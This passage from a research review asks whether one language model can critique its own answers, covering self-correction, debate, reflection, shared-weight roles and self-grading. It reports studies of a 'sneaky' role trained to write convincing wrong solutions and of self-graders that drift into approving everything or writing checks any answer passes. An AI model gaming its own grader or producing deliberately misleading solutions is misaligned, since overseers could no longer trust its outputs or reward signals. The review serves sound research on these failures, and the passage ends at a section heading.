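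Shared errors also affect judges. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers in place of an answer key, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their answers right whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong among models from the same company. Kenton and colleagues' solver, critic and judge all came from the Gemini family, so all three could in principle miss the same misconception. However, their judge read an argument before voting, whereas Kim, Garg and colleagues only compared answers.

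The best reply to the blind-spot argument is that a solver and critic with the same weights don't always make the same errors. Sampling is random, so a model that solves a problem in four attempts out of ten can fail as solver and succeed as critic. Abbasloo and Cheng's critic, for example, was often right when the solver was wrong. The blind-spot argument is much stronger for misconceptions that appear in every attempt. Abbasloo and Cheng left out questions that the model never got right, so their results provide little evidence about those misconceptions.

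### Errors that a model can fix but doesn't

Some apparent blind spots come from where an error appears in the prompt rather than from missing knowledge. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. In one example, the model corrects a user who claims that 1 + 1 is 3, but ends its turn without a correction when the same claim is placed in its own reply.

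Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

For example, a model that recovers from 60% of errors in the user's message but only 21% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot across 14 models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced it by 76%.

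The likely cause is that ordinary fine-tuning data contain few corrections. In the non-reasoning datasets Tsui examined, the typical example had no words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example had 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. This supports the reply that a critic with the same weights can find errors the solver misses, if it reads them as someone else's or has learned to look for them.

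But the experimenter had inserted those errors, and the models knew how to avoid many of them. Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When these were presented as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A critic in a fresh context has to deal with errors of this kind, so the sceptics' case still holds for the errors that matter most. It is less clear how many of the remaining errors the models lacked the knowledge to find and how many they could have found with training.

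### Self-correction before anyone trained for it

The sceptical view dates from experiments with earlier chatbots. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again. The table shows the models' accuracy on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions on everyday knowledge).

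| Model and test | First answer (%) | After one review (%) | After two reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

Earlier studies that reported gains from self-correction had used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right. With that help, GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K rose to 84.3%. In the example above, this amounts to setting f to zero, so the model could fix wrong answers without changing correct ones. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not tell whether their own reasoning was correct.

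Huang and colleagues also found that a poor initial prompt could make self-correction look useful. On one constrained writing task, a previous study had reported that self-correction raised the score from 44% to 67%. When they stated the requirements more clearly at the start, the first answer scored 81.8%, and reviewing it reduced the score to 75.1%.

These results come from prompting a model to criticize itself, without training it to do so. The wording of the prompt made a large difference, since Llama-2 still scored 58.0% on GSM8K after one review when asked to verify its answer and explain. Training makes an even larger difference. Abbasloo and Cheng's models learned to weigh criticism well enough that it no longer lowered their scores, though it barely raised them.

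### Voting instead of arguing

A debate uses several responses, so a fair test compares it with another method that uses the same number. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate GSM8K problems for two rounds, which took nine responses and gave 83.0% accuracy. A majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, extended the comparison to seven benchmarks. They used five copies of a model and nine forms of debate, which differed in who read whose answers and in the number of rounds. The table gives average accuracy, with the best form of debate in the last column.

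| Model | One copy (%) | Vote without debate (%) | Best debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.9 |

Arithmetic accounts for much of Qwen's result. On simple sums, the vote was right 99% of the time, but accuracy was 67% after five rounds in which each copy read all the others' answers. On five of the seven benchmarks, at least one form of debate beat the vote by one to three points, though the best of nine attempts will often be slightly ahead by luck.

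Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, using the model of belief that Liu and colleagues later extended. In this model, an agent adds its peers' answers to its own counts. Suppose an agent has a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6. It then reads five answers, each with a 0.6 chance of being right. On average, three are right and two are wrong, so the counts become 6 and 4, and the belief is still 0.6.

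A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Individual debates will move an agent towards or away from the truth, but on average debate makes no difference. The theorem requires that an agent's peers are, on average, as likely to be right as the agent itself.

Agents in the theorem's model count their peers' answers but learn nothing from their reasons, so the theorem doesn't prove that arguments are useless. A good critique shows why an answer is wrong, which could favour the truth even when most peers are mistaken. Whether real models respond to critiques this way is an empirical question. In these experiments, the copies' average accuracy barely changed from round to round.

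Choi and colleagues tried to steer debates towards correct answers. When they used the answer key to lock in any right answer as soon as a copy gave it, Qwen's average rose to between 82% and 84%. Without the key, they had copies keep any answer that matched the majority, or sometimes adopt the majority's answer. Both changes improved the debates, but only to about 76%, just short of the plain vote. Different personas helped in one case, questions in professional medicine, where debate between agents prompted to act as a doctor, a psychologist and so on reached 84.2%, against 82.4% for a vote.

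Debate is more likely to help when models are trained for it. Liu and colleagues trained models on conflicting solutions, and these models did better after a debate than in a vote beforehand. But the debate used ten responses and the vote only five, so a vote over ten responses from the same models might have done as well.

Voting can't correct a shared misconception either. Choi and colleagues prove that a large enough vote will almost certainly be right, even if each copy is right less than half the time, as long as the right answer is the most likely one. If a wrong answer is the most likely, more votes make the error more certain. Mixing models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%,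 though some of the shortfall may come from giving weaker models an equal vote. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, so a critic that could recognise it would have done far better than the vote.

### Reflections that repeat the answer

The sceptics' second objection is that self-critical text often changes nothing. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 reasoning traces from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. They used another language model to mark every line where a trace reached a possible final answer, and counted everything after the first such line as reflection. People who checked a sample of 100 traces agreed with 94% of the 426 marks.

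Kang and colleagues then compared each answer with the next one in the same trace. Suppose the right answer is 15 and a trace arrives at 12, 12, 15 and 15. The first of its three reflections repeats the wrong answer, the second corrects it, and the third confirms the correction.

More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, while a useful critic would do the opposite.

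These percentages understate the value of self-criticism. The method counts only what happens after a complete answer, so if a model abandons a bad step halfway through and starts again, the correction counts as ordinary reasoning. Also, most first answers were right, so most reflections had nothing to correct.

In a further experiment, Kang and colleagues measured this more fairly by training a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B at its first possible answer. Stopping there used 29.9% fewer tokens but reduced accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, raising the error rate from 15.3% to 19.1%. Continuing past the first answer had therefore removed about a fifth of the errors, or somewhat less if the detector sometimes stopped the model too soon. So reflection does fix some errors, though few for the number of tokens it uses. On the 2025 AIME, stopping early lowered accuracy by 5.8 points.

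### Why the repetition still helps in training

Reflections were more useful as training data. Kang and colleagues took traces that reached the right answer more than six times and made six training sets by cutting them off at the first possible answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They fine-tuned one model with seven billion parameters and one with eight billion on each set. Every set had 28 million tokens, so the one with the longest traces covered 3,405 questions, while the one with the shortest covered 6,754.

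Models trained on the longest traces scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections accounted for only 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer traces help the model solve new problems on the first attempt because they show several approaches to the same problem.

In another experiment, training on traces that corrected a wrong answer worked about as well as training on traces that only confirmed a right one. The share of training questions with correcting traces varied from none to all, but accuracy hardly changed, and the chance that the model would change a wrong answer to a right one stayed at about 4% to 6%. Reinforcement learning also improved first answers more than reflection. In one 32-billion-parameter model, it raised the accuracy of first answers by 4.6 points and the gain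 from reflection by 0.3.

The finding helps explain why Zhao and colleagues' training with a critic mostly improved the solver's first answers. It also lets supporters of self-argument reply that training on arguments could be worthwhile even if the arguments rarely change an answer. But a sceptic can accept all of this and still say that extra approaches to a problem may be good practice for the solver without amounting to opposition.

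### Can a model learn to reflect better?

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied what models do when they double-check a finished answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five answers, all for formatting errors. QwQ corrected none and changed three correct answers to wrong ones. The checks mostly repeated the earlier reasoning and rarely examined possible causes of error.

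The researchers then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each trace after the first wrong answer and prompted the model to look for the cause of the error, consider what would have happened under other choices, and change its strategy. The model reached the right answer in 43 of the 62 cases.

This is strong evidence against the claim that the model lacks the knowledge to correct itself. It is weaker evidence that the model can be its own critic, because the researchers already knew that all 62 answers were wrong. That removed any risk of spoiling right answers, as the answer key did in the early self-correction studies. Chen and colleagues would have needed to give the same prompt after right answers to measure that risk. They also report that a newer model, MiniMax-M2, monitors itself more effectively, so part of the weakness may be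 specific to one generation of models.

Words that signal reflection, such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", are a poor guide to how much checking a reasoning trace contains. In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) blocked such words in two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the models could still check their work. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 63.7% to 66.0% on a broad set of reasoning tasks but fell from 91.2% to 89.5% on GSM8K. The limit of 4,096 tokens per response may have favoured the blocked versions if they wrote more briefly.

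### Paying a model to sound divided

If visible disagreement helped a model reason, rewarding it should help too. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* tests this directly on five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. One version of the training prompted the model to reason in several voices, with labels such as "Curious voice" and "Sceptical voice", and gave it a bonus for returning to an earlier voice. The reward also depended on how many distinct voices appeared. A program compared numerical representations of their meaning so that two voices with nearly the same label or message would not count as distinct. In the plain version, the model could reason in any way and was rewarded for the right answer.

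The researchers tested the models on KAIROS, a benchmark of 3,000 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered alone, then answered again after seeing the choices of three to six simulated players. Some players agreed with the model's first answer and others opposed it. Occasionally, the model's first answer was wrong and the opposing players gave the right one. A record of earlier rounds made some players look more trustworthy than others.

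Plain training, which simply rewarded correct answers, did best, with an average accuracy of 65.6% alone and 60.7% under peer pressure. Averaging the published results over all five models and four subject areas gives about 62% and 57% for the models trained to debate, and 57% and 52% for the models before training. Peer pressure therefore lowered accuracy by about five points in all three groups. Enforced debate improved overall accuracy, but by less than plain training did.

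The one exception was when the researchers kept the debate prompt but rewarded only the answer, which left the models' robustness to peer pressure about 1% better than before training. The difference is small, but it suggests that the reward for distinct voices may have done more harm than the debate format.

The best objection to this experiment is that a model could earn the extra reward without finding an error. Zhao and colleagues rewarded correct verdicts, which better tests whether rewarding criticism helps, but this did only slightly better on MATH-500 than rewarding the solver alone.

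## Do the roles stay separate when they share weights?

Whether a critic that shares the solver's weights can be a real opponent depends partly on how separate the two roles are. The roles can be separate in three senses.

- *Behaviour.* The network writes differently in each role. Comparing its outputs can show this, but for an argument a difference in tone is not enough. The critic has to catch errors that the solver makes.
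- *Training signals.* Each role learns from its own successes and failures. The evidence is in how the training program calculates advantages and how much of each update comes from each role's text.
- *Internal representations.* The network's activations differ according to who is speaking. Researchers have to measure the activations to show this, because different outputs can come from small differences inside the network.

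### An honest role and a dishonest one

The clearest case of opposite behaviour from the same weights comes from OpenAI. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prompted one model to solve school mathematics problems in either a "helpful" or a "sneaky" role. The helpful role earns a reward for correct, convincing solutions, and the sneaky role for incorrect, convincing ones. A separate model of a different size, the verifier, scores how convincing each solution is.

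A solution that fits the role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't. In the sneaky role, a wrong solution that the verifier scores at 0.2 gets a higher reward than a right one scored at 0.9, and a wrong one scored at 0.9 gets the highest reward of the three. Training alternates between the two models. The verifier first learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using an answer key and samples from earlier rounds. The solving model then trains against it, playing each role half the time.

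The two roles became more different over the rounds. The helpful role solved more problems, and people working under a time limit judged its solutions more accurately. The sneaky role's mistakes became subtler. GPT-4 rated its individual steps as more correct on average, and people judged its solutions less accurately.

Shared weights therefore don't prevent a network from learning opposite behaviours when the reward matches the prompt. When the two conflicted, in Kenton and colleagues' deception test, the network learned the rewarded behaviour instead of the prompted one. Together, the two experiments suggest that a prompt can assign a role, but that the role survives training only if the reward supports it.

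A sneaky solver has an easier task than a critic, though, because it can use all of the helpful solver's knowledge and then spoil the answer, whereas a critic has to find something the solver missed. The experiment shows that one network can play roles with opposite aims. Sceptics can accept that, because their objection is about shared knowledge.

Kirchner and colleagues also prove a theorem about an idealised version of the game, in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the solving model then chooses its best response. An equilibrium of this kind exists exactly when the helpful role can always give right answers that the verifier accepts while the verifier rejects every wrong answer. The proof assumes that the solving model can give any solution to any problem in either role, so what it learns in one role doesn't limit what it can do in the other, but this assumption doesn't hold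 for a real network with shared weights.

The helpful role also ended up less accurate than a model trained only to be right, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a way to avoid this tax by splitting the helpful role in two. A solver learns to be right, and a translator learns to put its solution into a form that the verifier can check. This suggests that at least part of the loss came from training one output to be both right and easy to check, rather than from sharing weights with the sneaky role.

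### A baseline for each role

When two roles compete, their rewards may differ for reasons unrelated to skill. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each role its own baseline, as does Self-RedTeam, which comes from an overlapping team. In SPIRAL, one model plays both sides of noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker, and a negotiation game. The winner gets +1, the loser gets −1, and a draw gives both players 0.

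Suppose the player who moves first wins 80 games out of 100 and loses the other 20. The first player's average reward is 0.6 and the second player's is −0.6. The average over both is zero, so subtracting a common average changes nothing, and a first player who was likely to win anyway gets full credit for winning. SPIRAL instead calculates the advantage of role p as

A_p = R_p − b_p

R_p is the role's reward in this game, and b_p is a running average of that role's rewards. After each game, b_p becomes 95% of its old value plus 5% of the latest reward.

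| Result | Reward | Advantage with a common baseline | Advantage with a baseline per role |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player wins | +1 | +1 | +0.4 |
| First player loses | −1 | −1 | −1.6 |
| Second player wins | +1 | +1 | +1.6 |
| Second player loses | −1 | −1 | −0.4 |

With separate baselines, an expected result changes the model much less than a surprising one. The main problem with a common baseline is noise, although Wang and colleagues describe it as bias. Subtracting any constant leaves the average update the same over a very large number of games, but over a few games a common baseline makes almost everything the first player wrote more probable, whether or not it helped. In this example, giving each role its own baseline reduces the mean squared advantage from 1 to 0.64.

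Without role baselines, SPIRAL's model stopped reasoning and produced bare moves such as "bet". Its reasoning traces shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150. With the baselines, traces stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters, and the score on general reasoning tests rose from 40% to 47%. SPIRAL places the start of the collapse within 100 steps in one passage and after 200 in another.

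The model's reasoning disappeared altogether, even on mathematics problems, so the collapse doesn't look like one role overwriting the other. To find out whether sharing weights made the collapse worse, the researchers would also have needed to train two separate networks without baselines.

With the baselines in place, training the shared policy on the three games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training it to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model raised the score to only 39.7%.

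One set of weights was also trained on three games, with mixed results. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, this model won 53.9% of poker games, compared with 48.5% for a model trained only on poker. It won 33.2% of negotiations, compared with 39.1% for a model trained only on negotiation. Every model had 400 training steps, so the specialists had more practice at their own game.

### When one side always wins

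Separate baselines stop working if the result becomes certain. If the first player wins every game, its baseline rises to 1 and the second player's falls to −1. Both advantages are then zero, so the loser learns nothing, even though it has the most room to improve.

Wang and colleagues found this in games played through open conversation. During self-play in a negotiation game, the model's reward and the length of its games grew, which looked like progress, but its win rate against a fixed outside opponent fell. They track the problem by measuring how varied the results are. The measure equals 1 if wins, draws and losses are equally common and 0 if every game has the same result. In the example with 80 wins and 20 losses, it is about 0.46.

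Their remedy keeps two running averages for each role, one fast and one slow. If the two agree and the results hardly vary, the program treats training as stuck and raises the baseline for the usual result while lowering it for rare ones, so an unexpected win gets a large advantage. Qwen3-4B-Base won 32.4% of negotiations against three outside models when trained this way, compared with 16.8% when trained with SPIRAL's method.

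A solver and critic can get stuck in the same way. This happened to the pair Kenton and colleagues trained when the critic had no word limit, and a separate baseline would not have helped either one learn from it.

### One adapter or several

Separate baselines keep the roles' scores apart, but every update still changes the same weights. Zeng and colleagues tested whether this matters by comparing one adapter shared by all roles with a separate adapter for each type of role. They trained three kinds of team with each setup, on mathematics and on code, using Qwen3 models of three sizes, for a total of 36 training runs.

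The first team was the solver and critic described earlier, in which the critic can send an answer back. In the second, three voters answer and an aggregator decides the final answer. In the third, a planner instructs three workers and a synthesiser writes the answer. Every role received the team's outcome reward, and the program compared outputs only within the same role. The scores were therefore equally separate whether or not the roles shared weights, and the main difference between the two arrangements was in the weights.

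The table shows the best mathematics accuracies within the first 300 steps. The last column shows the separate adapters' lead, in percentage points, at the last step tested in both runs.

| Team | Model size | Separate adapters (%) | Shared adapter (%) | Later lead of separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver and critic | 0.6B | 39.5 | 29.5 | +8.6 |
| Solver and critic | 1.7B | 57.6 | 50.5 | +2.0 |
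| Solver and critic | 4B | 75.2 | 65.8 | +7.8 |
| Voters and aggregator | 0.6B | 28.5 | 28.3 | −2.3 |
| Voters and aggregator | 1.7B | 50.9 | 46.5 | −5.8 |
| Voters and aggregator | 4B | 68.1 | 59.4 | −1.9 |
| Planner and workers | 0.6B | 36.0 | 31.6 | +1.1 |
| Planner and workers | 1.7B | 55.5 | 52.3 | −1.6 |
| Planner and workers | 4B | 67.9 | 69.6 | −9.1 |

The solver and critic did better with separate adapters at every size, peaking 7 to 10 points higher. The other teams usually peaked higher with separate adapters too, but most then lost that advantage. On code, separate adapters peaked higher in eight of nine comparisons, mostly by less than three points.

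Each result comes from a single run, and Zeng and colleagues treat peaks within about two points as ties. When the solver and critic had separate adapters, each adapter was as large as the shared one, and the two together received more updates per training step. The extra capacity and updates may explain part of the gap.

### How a short verdict dominates the update

In the voting team with 1.7 billion parameters, the aggregator wrote 163 tokens on average and each voter wrote 2,241. The aggregator produced a quarter of the outputs but accounted for 76% to 90% of the gradient, which sets the direction of each update. In the solver and critic team of the same size, the critic accounted for 79% to 95% of the gradient.

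The imbalance arises because the program averages the training loss over each output's tokens before combining outputs. A short verdict and a long solution therefore count equally in the loss, and each verdict token counts about 14 times as much as a solution token. Even with this equal weighting, the verdict has more influence on the model, because different tokens push the model's weights in different directions and more of these pushes cancel in a long output.

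As a rough estimate, if the pushes were random, the average push of an output would shrink with the square root of its length, so one verdict would push about 3.7 times as hard as one solution. With three solutions for every verdict, the aggregator's share would be about 68%, not far below the share Zeng and colleagues measured. When they averaged over all tokens, the share fell to about a quarter or less. On code, where the aggregator and voters wrote outputs of similar length, the share was between 15% and 33%.

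The aggregator's gradient was just as dominant with separate adapters, but it changed only the aggregator's adapter. With a shared adapter, it also changes the weights that the voters use. The shared adapter moved farther per training step than the fastest separate adapter in 17 of 18 comparisons, so it wasn't changing too little. Most of the gradient behind those changes came from the short verdicts.

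### What reweighting fixed and what it didn't

Zeng and colleagues then multiplied each output's loss by the average length for its role, which gave the voters more influence. The shared voting team reached 90% of its gain by step 136 instead of step 281. Its accuracy peaked at 49.2%, close to the separate adapters' 50.9%.

It then fell by 14.5 points. The voters wrote increasingly long answers, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 25% to 56%. The ordinary shared team, which learned slowly, lost only 0.9 points after its peak. The aggregator's dominance therefore slowed the voters' learning, but it also seems to have kept them from drifting.

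Unequal influence also explains only part of the voters' slow learning. Reweighting closed 56% of the early gap in accuracy between shared and separate voters, and 43% of the gap at the peak. The rest may come from conflicts between the roles, or from chance, since this was again a single run.

The separate voting team had declined in a similar way. Its three voters shared one adapter, which was updated three times per training step. When Zeng and colleagues merged these updates into one, accuracy kept rising to 60.9% at step 470 and was 58.9% at step 500. At step 400, the separate team with merged updates scored 56.3%, compared with 48.6% for the ordinary shared team. This supports separate weights more strongly than the original comparison did, but the shared team was still receiving four updates per step and might also have improved if they had been merged.

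### How differently the trained roles behave

Even with one adapter, the roles came to behave differently. *Entropy* measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so a model that is nearly certain of each token has low entropy. By step 290, the shared voters' entropy had risen by 40%, while the aggregator's had fallen by almost half.

The difference was much larger with separate adapters. The voters' entropy rose to about 12 times its early level, while the aggregator's fell by a fifth. But this was the run in which the voters got worse, so greater separation did not mean better reasoning.

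A distinctive critic may still judge poorly. The shared critic with four billion parameters almost always rejected unfinished answers. Among finished answers, it accepted 362 of 836 right ones and 85 of 200 wrong ones, or about 43% of each. Before training, it had accepted 79% of right answers and 33% of wrong ones, though the untrained solver's errors may have been easier to spot.

Separate weights didn't produce a critic that could tell right finished answers from wrong ones either. The critic with its own adapter accepted 543 of 548 right ones and 10 of 11 wrong ones. It too mainly checked whether an answer was finished, and its solver had learned to leave most uncertain answers unfinished on the first attempt.

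### A searcher and an answerer

A second comparison, with different roles, also favours separate adapters, though by less. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) trained a searcher to find documents and a generator to either answer questions from them or decline to answer. The searcher earns a reward if the documents are sufficient and the generator accepts them. The generator earns a reward for a right answer, or for declining when the documents are insufficient.

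The shared policy used one adapter and the separate policies used two, each half the size, so both arrangements added the same number of weights. The shared adapter did slightly better early in training, perhaps because the roles learned from each other, but the separate adapters overtook it. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy over seven question-answering benchmarks was 39.8% with separate adapters and 38.5% with a shared one. For Qwen3-8B, it was 46.6% with separate adapters and 45.2% with a shared one.

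The learning rates differed between the two arrangements, and Park and colleagues tuned those of the separate adapters on Qwen3-8B to keep training stable. This difference could explain a gap of just over a point. In their main experiments, they trained all the weights of a single shared network instead of adapters, and it scored 42.3% and 47.2%, higher than either adapter arrangement. Sharing may lower scores less when the network has more weights to adjust, but they did not test this by fully training two separate networks.

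In both studies the roles cooperate, so neither shows what happens when a critic is rewarded when the solver fails. Opposed rewards might make interference worse, because an update that helps one role lowers the other's reward. But the roles also need much of the same knowledge, since a model that understands a proof better should be better at both writing and attacking it. Kenton and colleagues' results show that opposed roles can improve while sharing weights, but not whether they would have improved more with separate weights.

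### Who the network represents as speaking

Researchers can use a *probe*, a small classifier, to test whether the network internally distinguishes the solver's words from the critic's, which accuracy and gradients can't show. They record the network's activations while it reads an exchange, then train the probe to predict from them which role is speaking at each token.

A high score would not show that the network tracks the roles, because the critic's text in an ordinary exchange has both a critic's tag and a critical style, and the probe could be detecting either. To separate the two, the experimenter has to put text in the solver's style under the critic's tag, and the reverse. If the probe's prediction follows the tag, the network is tracking which role is supposed to be speaking. If it follows the style, the network may represent a solver that merely sounds doubtful as a critic.

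Even then, the probe would show only that the information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, the experimenter would have to alter that part of the activations and see whether the network's judgement of an objection changes.

Tsui's experiments on self-correction offer indirect evidence that both cues matter. Presenting an error as the user's made models more likely to correct it, but adding the word "Wait" had much of the same effect.

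### What this implies for voices in one trace

In these training experiments, each role had its own prompt, and the program tracked which tokens belonged to which role. The voices in Kim and colleagues' free-form traces have neither separate prompts nor marked boundaries. The network can still write differently in each voice, because its output depends on its own earlier words, including any "Wait". But the program can't calculate a separate baseline for each voice without those boundaries.

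Averaging would also give a short critique less weight inside a trace than as a separate output. If a 163-token critique follows a 2,241-token solution and the program averages over the whole trace, the critique has about 7% of the weight, whereas it would have half if the two were separate outputs. The same averaging that lets a short verdict dominate a team could therefore leave a short critique inside a trace with very little influence on training.

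Tags would let the program score and average each segment separately. Zhao and colleagues used separate rewards, which did part of this, but those rewards alone did not make the larger models' critics good judges.

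## Do the roles collude or collapse into agreement?

One network can learn two roles with opposite aims, as Kirchner and colleagues showed with their helpful and sneaky solvers. But the roles tend to stay opposed only while opposition earns more reward than agreement. When agreement earns more, training moves the roles towards it. This is collusion, though it doesn't require intent, and it can end in collapse, with a critic that approves every answer.

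### Better answers or a softer grader

The problem is easiest to see in a model that grades its own answers. Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes answer y, and let g(y) be the probability that the same model accepts y when it acts as the grader. The expected reward is

E = Σ π(y) × g(y)

added up over all possible answers. The same weights determine both π and g, so a small update changes the reward by

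ΔE = Σ g(y) × Δπ(y) + Σ π(y) × Δg(y)

The reward rises when the model writes more of the answers that the grader already accepts (the sum containing Δπ) or when the grader accepts more of what the model already writes (the sum containing Δg). Nothing in the formula favours better answers over a more lenient grader.

Suppose 60% of the model's answers are right, and the grader accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The expected reward is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. If the model improves until 70% of its answers are right, the reward rises to 0.72. It also rises to 0.72 if the answers stay the same and the grader starts accepting 45% of wrong ones. With the original grader, a model that was always right would get a reward of 0.9, while a grader that accepts everything gives a reward of 1 however accurate the model is.

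With a separate, fixed grader, Δg is zero, so leniency can't raise the reward. Alternatively, a designer can use the same weights for both roles but train only on the answers. Training then doesn't reward the grader for leniency, but the grader may still drift because every update changes its weights.

Leniency also weakens the lesson that each grade teaches. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, describe the strength of the training signal with Youden's index:

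J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

In the example, J falls from 0.6 to 0.45 when the grader becomes more lenient. A grader that accepts everything has a J of 0, and the model learns nothing from it. Zhao and colleagues' most lenient critic approved every right answer and 87% of the wrong ones, so its J was only 0.13. An unchanged grader can also become more lenient when the model it grades gets stronger. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a grader with no reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one.

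### Always-yes collapse

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier et al., 2026) tested self-grading on Command R7B, a small model from Cohere. DeepSeek-R1 first turned each training prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Command R7B then wrote a response and graded it by answering each question. The more often it answered Yes, the more reward it earned.

The researchers measured real progress with IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. With no safeguards, the model's score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400, which they call *always-yes collapse*. The reward rose during the same period, as the formula predicts if the grader is becoming more lenient.

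The fall seems to have come from letting the grader change, since a weak grader does not explain it by itself. When Dash and colleagues used a frozen copy of the initial model as the grader, the score after 200 steps was 73.8%, almost exactly where it started. Fixed external graders raised it to 82.4% or 84.0% in the same number of steps, depending on their size, so the initial model was too poor a grader to improve the score.

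Dash and colleagues point to a second problem as well. The responses that a model finds easiest to write may be the ones it is most likely to overrate. A grader can therefore do well on other models' responses and still misjudge its own. They added four stabilisers:

- *Repeated votes.* The grader answers each checklist question several times, which makes the reward less noisy.
- *Gold examples.* The model also trains as a grader on responses with known labels, so its standard doesn't come only from its own output.
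- *Replay examples.* The program adds recent responses from the model itself. It labels an item as satisfied if at least 75% of the votes were Yes, labels it as failed if at most 37.5% were, and leaves out anything in between.
- *A penalty on Yes votes.* When a response fails at least one item, the program penalises the Yes votes that the response received.

The penalty has a mathematical motivation. Suppose training finds the best policy for a given grader while staying close to a reference model, π_ref. Standard theory gives that policy as

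π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y) / β) / Z

R(y) is the grade, β sets how close the policy stays to the reference model, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the grader adds the same amount to every grade, the numerator and Z grow by the same factor, so π* doesn't change. To make good responses more probable, the grader has to raise their grades relative to the grades of the model's other responses. The penalty has roughly the effect of lowering those other grades.

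But the penalty has no effect once the grader approves every response, because the grader's own votes decide which responses have failed. Repeated votes and replay also rely on the model's judgement, and only the gold examples bring in outside information.

After 100 steps, a model with gold examples, three votes per question and a strong penalty scored 74.8% on IFEval. Cutting the penalty to a fifth of its strength raised the score to 75.6%, probably because the stronger penalty had also discouraged deserved approvals. Adding replay examples raised it to 76.3%, and using eight votes instead of three raised it to 77.0%.

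The full recipe therefore gained about three points over the initial model, compared with ten or eleven from a fixed outside grader after 500 steps. The differences between versions are small enough that some could be due to chance. The stabilised runs lasted only 100 steps, a quarter as long as the run that fell to 55.1%, so it is unclear how well the recipe would work in longer runs.

### Rewarding agreement itself

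Training can also collapse when there is no grader and the model is rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer. Samanta and colleagues used this reward in place of an answer key. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) studies why such training often helps at first and then fails, sometimes so badly that the model gives the same answer to every problem.

The failure appears only when training covers many problems. Rewarding the majority answer to a single problem just makes that answer more common. But when many problems share weights, a small shift towards one answer on all of them can reinforce itself. In Ding's simulations, doubling the strength of the connection between problems cut the number of problems needed for collapse to about a quarter. Removing the shared direction from a small transformer prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse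 back. Simulated models that started confident did not collapse.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that all the tested methods that draw their reward from the model itself eventually collapsed, whatever their settings. Such rewards strengthen the model's existing preferences, which helps only as long as those preferences tend to be right.

A critic rewarded for consensus can fail even more easily. *Sci-CoE* (2026) considers a critic that writes checks for the solver's work and earns a point whenever a solution passes. The critic can earn nearly every point by writing checks that any solution would pass, such as checks for correct formatting. The solver then passes without learning anything.

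One role can also stop contributing. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) examines a system in which one agent plans and another carries out the reasoning. Both influenced the result at the start of training. Later, the reasoning agent mostly summarised or copied the planner and had less influence, though a transcript would still look like a conversation between two agents.

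### Empty answers that are easy to grade

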